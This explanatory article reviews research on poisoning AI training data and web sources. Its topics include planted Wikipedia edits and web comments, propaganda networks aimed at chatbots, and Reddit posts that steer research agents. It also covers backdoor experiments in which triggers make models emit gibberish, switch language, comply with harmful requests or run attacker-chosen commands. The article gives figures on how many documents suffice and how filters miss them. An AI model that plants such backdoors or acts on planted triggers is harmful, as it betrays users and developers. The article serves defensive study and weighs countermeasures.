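An attack can work with far fewer pictures. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent, of their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60 percent of tests. In a similar experiment, they made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 percent of the time.

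They also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none.

### A hash for every picture

A dataset's maintainer can prevent this kind of substitution by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the code. The developer's download program recalculates the code and discards any picture whose code doesn't match the published one.

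Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes, and a developer who leaves the option off gets no protection.

The check also discards much harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. A strict check would discard 62 percent of the available pictures, presumably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an adversary can design a harmful picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

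A matching hash, like a signature on a dataset, doesn't show that the original was clean. A picture that an artist had altered with Nightshade before the hash was recorded would still pass the check.

### Wikipedia edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train models on snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia that a program makes twice a month. If a page contains a bad edit when the program copies it, the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the website a minute later. The program copied articles in a fixed order, so an adversary could predict when it would reach a particular one, usually to within about half an hour.

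Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that blocked accounts and editing limits would stop anyone from reaching that share in practice. Of the other language editions, 63 percent were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3 percent of articles. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

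The researchers propose two fixes. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over a longer period. English Wikipedia takes about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if a snapshot took 24 hours, a randomly timed bad edit would miss the copying of about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 percent

of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about 50 percent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would leave only a fifth as many.

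Both fixes work less well on articles with little activity and in languages with few editors, where a bad edit can last for days. An adversary with several accounts could also keep restoring the edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

### From a comment box to a training set

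A general web crawl has no trusted earlier copy and no editors who undo bad changes, and legitimate pages can change completely between visits. It also supplies far more text than Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training collection. About 97 percent of the documents available for that collection come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

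Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on an ordinary website would reach such a collection. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. A program then extracted the plain text, leaving out menus and other material that isn't part of the content. It kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5 percent passed the filters. The result is

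0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. An adversary who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the collection, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiment mentioned earlier, would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

Most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, and an adversary who skipped them would need only about 6,300 successful comments. But the estimate of 190,000 assumes the adversary could post on every page with comments. In a larger count of such pages, only about 23 percent had a form that accepted comments without an account. An adversary who could use only those forms and chose pages at random would have to try about 820,000 pages.

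Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia has of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13 percent, someone would have to comment on every page that has comments, which would take 68 million comments in a crawl of two billion pages.

### What the filters measure

The filters in HALFLIFE are those that developers at the Allen Institute for AI used for Dolma 3. They remove pages that would make poor training text and were not designed to find poison.

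| Filter | What it measures | Share of pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rules | Blocked web addresses, page length, word length, proportion of symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Estimated probability of English above 65 percent, and at least two very common English words | 40.4% of those left |
| Quality | A classifier's score, compared with a threshold for the page's topic | 47.1% of those left |

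Multiplying the three shares gives the 5.5 percent. The quality classifier is a small, fast program that learns from examples to recognise good training text. Developers generally train such classifiers on a substitute for quality, such as how much a page resembles Wikipedia or how educational it seems.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters all score the whole page. On a page of 1,000 words, a planted comment of average length is less than 4 percent of the text, so it can hardly change the page's language, share of symbols or quality score. The article above the comment largely determines whether the comment gets into the training set.

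Another experiment supports this explanation. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters. The rewriting did not significantly improve the survival rate. The filters do not check whether statements are true. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it had a quality score about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

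Another filter removed duplicate documents but did not affect survival. It compares whole documents, so two different articles with the same comment don't count as duplicates.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled text in better prose, which removes some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65 percent of planted claims that one product was better than another survived. But the trigger for a backdoor survived in only 7 percent of documents, and random characters in about 1 percent, because a model tends to drop meaningless strings when it paraphrases. Rewriting could therefore be useful against backdoors with odd triggers, including some that might need only 250 documents, but it would be much less effective against planted opinions in ordinary language.

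### Why advertisements do not get through

Anyone can also put text on other people's websites by buying advertising, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Nearly 93 percent of the slots were empty. A browser normally fills such a slot by running a small program, but Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

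The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. About three quarters of the ad slots now held a separate page from an advertising company's server, whose content does not become part of the main page's text. Another 5.6 percent contained text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, not advertisers' words. Advertising networks separate their content from the page for other reasons, but this also keeps it out of the training data.

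The study excludes sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner puts on the page directly. These ads can be ordinary text, so a crawler could well collect them.

### What the planted comments did to a model

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments affect models once they are in the training data. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of a sentence that differed only in which rival it favoured. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

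The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Its scores were:

| Share of training text planted | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At the lowest poison rate, the planted text moved the model's preference by 11.2 points, but only 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The test used 20 sentence pairs for each of three rivalries, so 2.3 points corresponds to only one or two pairs and could be chance. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points after fine-tuning, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0.

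The effect also depended on the format of the planted text. Text formatted as a conversation is easy to filter, so the researchers also tried the same content without question-and-answer labels. At the 0.1 percent rate, this version moved the largest model's preference by 18.2 points after pretraining, but no effect remained after fine-tuning.

Even the lowest of these rates requires many more comments than the 250 in the backdoor example. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001 percent of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. With an inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, the adversary would have to try to comment on nearly eight million pages.

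The inclusion rate comes from simulated comments because Graf and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not post on real websites. They substituted their planted comments for ones that had already passed each site's spam filter and moderators, so the study doesn't measure how many a website would have rejected. They did show that posting works on a private copy of WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, with its default settings, but site owners often change those settings.

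The results also come from a single set of filters, and companies may crawl and filter differently. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards. The decline after fine-tuning suggests that larger models might keep even less of a planted preference, but five model sizes and one fine-tuning recipe are not enough to be sure.

### Three controls for comments

Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with comments, none of which they tested.

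The most promising defence is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page. If the extraction program marked them, a developer could remove them or filter them separately, and a comment could no longer pass the filter just because the article above it was good. WordPress was present on 85 percent of pages with comments, so a program that recognised its layout would cover most of them. But removing every comment would lose readers' corrections and advice, and would leave almost nothing of a discussion forum. A separate filter would keep more, but it would have to score each comment on only about 40 words, and a false claim in fluent English should score well.

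A provenance weight makes text count for more or less in training depending on where it comes from. If a developer keeps only one in ten pages that accept comments without an account, an adversary who relies on those pages needs ten times as many comments to get the same number of documents into the training set. But the articles on those pages also count for less, although their authors did nothing wrong. It would be fairer to apply the weight only to the comments, which the developer would have to mark as in the first control. The adversary could also move to sites that require an account, where each comment would be harder to post.

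The third control compares a page with an earlier crawl of it and flags any new comments. This would flag every active discussion, because honest comments are new too. A developer could make better use of the comparison by accepting a new comment only if it is still there at the next crawl, which gives the site's owner time to delete spam. This delay works like the one proposed for Wikipedia, but it would do nothing on an abandoned blog, where no one deletes spam.

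A developer could also compare new comments across sites. One comment praising Boeing is unremarkable, but similar praise on 6,000 unrelated sites in the same month would be worth investigating. Rewording the comments would not hide the pattern, because they would still have to name the company. However, a popular new aircraft would produce the same pattern.

### What a chatbot learned and what it looked up

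Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a planted page can affect an answer without being in the training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page by searching, although Schneier presents the case as poisoned training data. A developer could hardly have crawled the page, trained a model on it and released the model within a day. The chatbots will stop repeating the ranking if the page disappears from search results, whereas a model trained on the page might not.

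### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in many languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites have few readers and are awkward to use, so the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* argues that they exist mainly to influence language models, a tactic the project calls "LLM grooming".

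In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. That may be true, but a chatbot that cites an article probably got it from a search rather than from its training data.

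Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, several times each, and got 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported the false claims, and 8 percent mentioned sites in the Pravda network, mostly while casting doubt on them. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers in which a chatbot had identified a claim as disinformation.

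Almost all the mentions came in answers to narrow questions about details that no major news outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than to successful grooming. Lawfare replies in effect that propagandists exploit such voids deliberately. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes two of the only three articles on a subject supplies most of the material on it, however small the network's share of the whole web.

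Later studies show how much the result depends on the questions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. When asked about contested claims on these subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false material in 70 percent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent. By contrast, Centrum.cz reports in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries.

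*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants search.

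The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. It multiplied survey results, populations, Google search trends and the typical length of a conversation, so an error in any of these affects the total. The estimate also doesn't separate answers that draw on training data from those that draw on web searches.

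To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to switch search off and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the network's articles. There is better evidence that crawls contain a lot of state media in general. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched FineWeb, a public collection of crawled text, with a database of state-controlled outlets. Articles from these outlets made up 17.8 percent of the Uyghur text, which shows that a few publishers can supply a large part of what a model learns from in a language with little text online. The figure doesn't measure poisoning, because most state outlets publish openly for human readers.

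Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such a list covers only sites that somebody has identified, and it misses copies of their articles elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a web image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. A similar rule for news would favour a network that publishes the same story on 150 sites, unless the developer counted those sites as one source.

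### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to help damage AI models. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), owners add links that lead crawlers to pages of deliberately wrong or harmful information. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to The Register, reports that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies.

This campaign targets model training rather than search. Neither outlet reports a measured effect on any model. One commenter in *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of the project, doubts that it would have much effect, because many recent improvements come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that doesn't rely on fresh web pages.

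Site owners decide what appears on their own sites, so no moderator will remove the campaign's links. But HALFLIFE's results suggest that a page made up entirely of planted text is easier to filter than text planted inside an honest article, because the filters score only the planted text. If many sites link to the same pages, a developer can also block those addresses or remove the duplicates. Fluent text with a few subtle errors would be harder to remove, since these filters don't check facts. But the campaign aims to degrade models generally, which requires a much larger share of the data than a backdoor does.

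### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies how short planted posts affect research agents, programs that run many web searches and write a report from the results. The Cornell Tech researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users write the content. The same few pages often came up for differently worded questions.

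The researchers then simulated an attack by adding about 13 words to the search result for one such page per topic. The words recommended a nonexistent product or business. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76 percent of runs. When they did, the invented name appeared in 38 to 51 percent of reports. Across all runs, including those that never retrieved the page, it appeared in 22 to 37 percent of reports, which better measures the overall risk.

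The experiment changed only what the agents read and left the underlying language model the same, so it provides no evidence about training. A developer might later crawl the same Reddit comment, but the comment would have to pass the extraction and filtering steps in HALFLIFE.

Press reports made the result sound broader than it was. Arab48 wrote that 13 words could be enough to influence some answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For the two companies' products, Zhang and colleagues only counted the sources cited in reports the research tools generated. They did not attack the products, because that would have required posting false information on the real web. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent from OpenAI's Deep Research, so their exposure may differ greatly.

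After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there, and the moderators changed their rules. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements and similar substances. A planted recommendation for an invented compound appeared in 10 percent of the reports. These questions varied more than the earlier ones, so the agent retrieved the altered page less often.

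An outlier filter did not help. Such filters often look for text that is hard for a language model to predict, since some older attacks produced garbled strings. Here the planted snippets were slightly easier to predict than ordinary Reddit comments, so the filter would have discarded more legitimate text than poison. Even with the rule reversed, the best of three methods would have identified the planted snippet in a random pair of one planted and one ordinary text only 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

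Checking the finished report did not work either, because a report with the planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other.

Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack from those sites. In a test on one agent, another model's average rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that such ratings mostly reflect how well the agent writes, and may miss what a report loses without people's own experience. That experience may be most of the useful evidence for a question about the best brunch in town.

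## How few documents change a language model

The earlier calculations about daily checks and planted comments assumed that 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor. That figure comes from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, who trained 72 language models to find out whether larger models need more poison. The number needed stayed about the same while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. As training sets grow, such an attack therefore becomes harder to detect with a control that looks for changes in the data as a whole. But the planted behaviour was simple, and attacks with other aims may need far more documents.

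### 250 documents at four sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text.

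The planted documents contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish when a prompt contains the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability of each token in the output. A perplexity of 200 corresponds to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

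The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these shares of the training text:

| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.0003% |

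The failed attacks also suggest that the poisoned documents' share of the training text does not decide whether an attack works. When the smallest model trained on half the usual amount of text, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028 percent of it and had too little effect. In the largest model, 250 documents worked at about a seventeenth of that share.

### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many planted items the model had trained on.

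A training program adjusts the model after each batch of examples, and the attack needed more planted items when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments for the attack to work. In a test with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 items. Concentrated poison is also easier for a daily check to notice.

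Fine-tuning took fewer examples. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German. Between 50 and 90 planted examples brought the success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The planted examples made up 5 to 9 percent of the smaller dataset and 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the larger one.

In another test, they taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted this equation to the results:

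success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of planted examples. For a success rate of 80 percent, it gives a k of about 30 at n = 1,000 and about 34 at n = 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the measurements can produce a different equation, so it is a poor guide to datasets of other sizes.

The required number also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. In one GPT-3.5 test, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90.

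### Why the count can matter more than the share

A simplified model with one parameter, θ, shows how both rules can be right. Let the clean data favour θ = 0 and resist any change with strength h, while the poison pushes θ upwards with strength g. Training then minimises

(1 − ε)(h/2)θ² − εgθ

For a small poison rate ε, the minimum is near θ = εg/h, and the loss on clean data rises by about

ε²g² / (2h)

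If ordinary text depends heavily on this parameter, h is large and the clean data limits the damage. Reducing the amount of poison tenfold then reduces the harm a hundredfold.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that this squared relationship generally holds when the loss is smooth and the clean optimum is well defined. In the paper's training runs, the damage grew with the poison rate, but the exponent was not exactly two and changed with model size and training time. These experiments measured perplexity on clean text, not the success of a backdoor, and used larger poison rates than most backdoor studies.

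If honest text never contains the trigger, h is close to zero for the response to it. Hardly anything pulls θ back, so each planted example moves it by about ηg, where η is the learning rate. After k examples,

θ ≈ kηg

This formula does not include the size of the dataset. It also suggests why a higher learning rate reduces the number of examples needed. A real network has billions of interacting parameters, so the formula is only a rough explanation.

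Model size may also contribute. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution. In the main experiment, the amount of text and the size of the model mostly grew together, and where Souly and colleagues held model size fixed, they varied the text only fourfold. The evidence is therefore weaker for a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

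### Studies that report a share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean data to make chatbots. When 0.1 percent of the pre-training data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false facts.

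They tested lower rates only for the gibberish attack, which clearly worked at 0.001 percent but not at 0.0001 percent. The higher rate is about six times the share that worked in Souly's largest model, so the studies' results seem to conflict on how much poison an attack needs.

The disagreement largely disappears when the planted text is measured in tokens in both studies. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent of the training data was about a million tokens and 0.0001 percent was about 100,000. Souly's attack failed with about 168,000 planted tokens and worked with 420,000. Both results are compatible with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens. The comparison is rough, because the planted documents differed and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning. They also could not separate the effect of the number of planted tokens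 from the effect of their share of the data, since every model trained on the same amount of text.

The poisoned share of the training data is more informative when honest text contradicts the poison. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied false medical information planted in The Pile, a public collection of training text. The US health agency AHRQ (2025) reports in its summary of the study that even a small amount of this false information could produce harmful models.

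As with Nightshade's altered pictures, the effect of planted articles may depend on their share of the data on one subject. If 250 are planted among 1,000 honest articles about a rare medicine, they make up 20 percent of the total, but among a million about blood pressure they make up only 0.025 percent. The study's supplement lists terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure among the most frequent in The Pile, and names of specific medicines among the rarest, so rare medicines are probably easier targets.

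### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data sometimes fails to dilute poisoned data, and it can even make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but the prompts for them contained the name Michael. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and this copy never answered in German.

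When the training data also included 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael, but not to prompts that mentioned other names. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. Let a be the influence of the number task on the model's use of German and b the influence of the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data determines only their sum:

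a + b = 1

Training on these examples alone tends to link German to the task, so the name has little effect in an ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the German instruction, so training on them pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues marked 500 digits with a white patch and labelled them "7". When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the share of other patched digits misclassified as "7" rose from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

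A developer who tests a supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on that data alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when a model is trained on the full mixture. Even with clean data in the mixture, the effect in the German experiment required a minimum number of poisoned lists, and unrelated clean data alone did not produce it.

### One correct flag in 4,000

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, those documents make up a smaller share of a larger training set. The total variation limit from the daily check implies that 250 documents among a billion can change the frequency of any feature by at most 0.000025 percentage points.

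Chance variation also shrinks in a larger dataset, but more slowly. Suppose a share p of N honest documents has a certain feature, and an adversary replaces k random documents with planted ones that all have it. If documents are independent, the change in standard deviations is about

k × √((1 − p) / (pN))

The 250 posts with links in the daily check equaled about one standard deviation among a million posts. Among a billion documents, 250 would equal only 0.03 standard deviations. A rare trigger would stand out more if the developer happened to count it, but a web crawl also contains many harmless strings that occur about 250 times, such as usernames and product codes.

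A filter that judges each document separately doesn't lose its accuracy when the dataset grows. However, its flags become less useful for finding an attack. Let t be the share of planted documents that it catches and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

tε / (tε + f(1 − ε))

Suppose a billion documents include 250 planted ones, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 planted documents and a million clean ones, so only about one flag in 4,000 would be correct. Reviewing each flagged document for a minute would take more than 16,000 hours.

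The total number of flags wouldn't reveal the attack either. That total would vary by about 1,000 between clean datasets of this size by chance alone, which is four times the number of planted documents the filter catches. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in four million.

If a second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would reduce the list to about 245 planted and 1,000 clean documents. Their mistakes would probably be correlated, though, because both filters may well flag the same unusual text.

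But a developer who discards every flagged document doesn't need most flags to be correct. Discarding a million documents removes 0.1 percent of the dataset and leaves two or three planted ones, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly's experiment. The loss could still be serious if many of the discarded clean documents were in the same small language.

If a filter catches 99 percent of poison, the adversary needs to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through, but it is unclear whether any filter can catch that much of the poison designed to pass it. In the earlier tests on fine-tuning data from a crowd of contributors, the best filter found about 39 percent. At that rate, the adversary needs about 410 documents. For pretraining data, I think the share of poison a filter catches matters more than the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, as long as the developer can do without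 the clean documents it removes.

### Does further training remove the backdoor?

Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. How quickly it faded depended on how they had spread the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why. Clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a partly faded backdoor could be harder to find by accident.

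Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. Training on 100 or more German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. The researchers could do this because they knew which behaviour to correct, which a developer usually would not know.

In Zhang's tests, ordinary chatbot training did not remove the gibberish backdoor. A fourth attack, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after this training, though the poisoned models often gave incoherent replies when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

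### Objections and a test with a harmful aim

Zhang and colleagues think a perplexity filter might catch the planted gibberish, but they expect poison in normal English to pass most filters. The German translations in the Pythia test and the fluent answers in the fine-tuning tests contained no gibberish, so the number of documents matters even without it. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker on the open web would first have to get them past the filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that this would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages.

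The planted behaviour was also mild, and Anthropic describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning of the largest models more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a more dangerous aim, which was to make an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

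At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts in the largest model when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string. On a single attempt, the average success rates were 50.9 percent with ordinary text and 1.8 percent with a rare string. The models performed normally on ordinary tasks, so general tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

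These results required far more than 250 documents, since a rate of 0.1 percent corresponded to about 500,000 planted documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single training run. Another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent, so the difference is probably due to chance. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger at these low rates.

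Although the experiment is not a direct replication, it suggests that 250 documents is a poor single estimate for all kinds of backdoor. It also gives little reason to think larger models are safer. With the amounts of poison and clean text fixed, the success rate for the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. However, individual runs varied widely, and results from three small models are not enough to show that the trend continues in the largest models in use.

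The experiment also weakens the objection about gibberish. Poison formatted as conversations would be easier to filter, but it worked much less well than poison written as ordinary prose. In the largest model, conversational poison succeeded on only 3.2 percent of prompts with the ordinary trigger.

### Checking answers and actions

Some controls can work even if the developer never finds the poison. Alber and colleagues propose comparing a model's medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. If an answer contains a relationship missing from the graph, a program can flag it. This works whether the error came from 250 poisoned documents or an honest mistake.

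The check can also flag correct advice about a new treatment until someone updates the graph. The check suits medicine because experts have already recorded many of the facts, but it would be much less useful for a claim that one company's products are better than another's.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting what the agent can access, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. A backdoor has to produce a visible command to do this kind of harm, even if the documents that planted it looked ordinary. But people also have legitimate reasons to ask agents to download and run programs, so a strict rule would interrupt their work.
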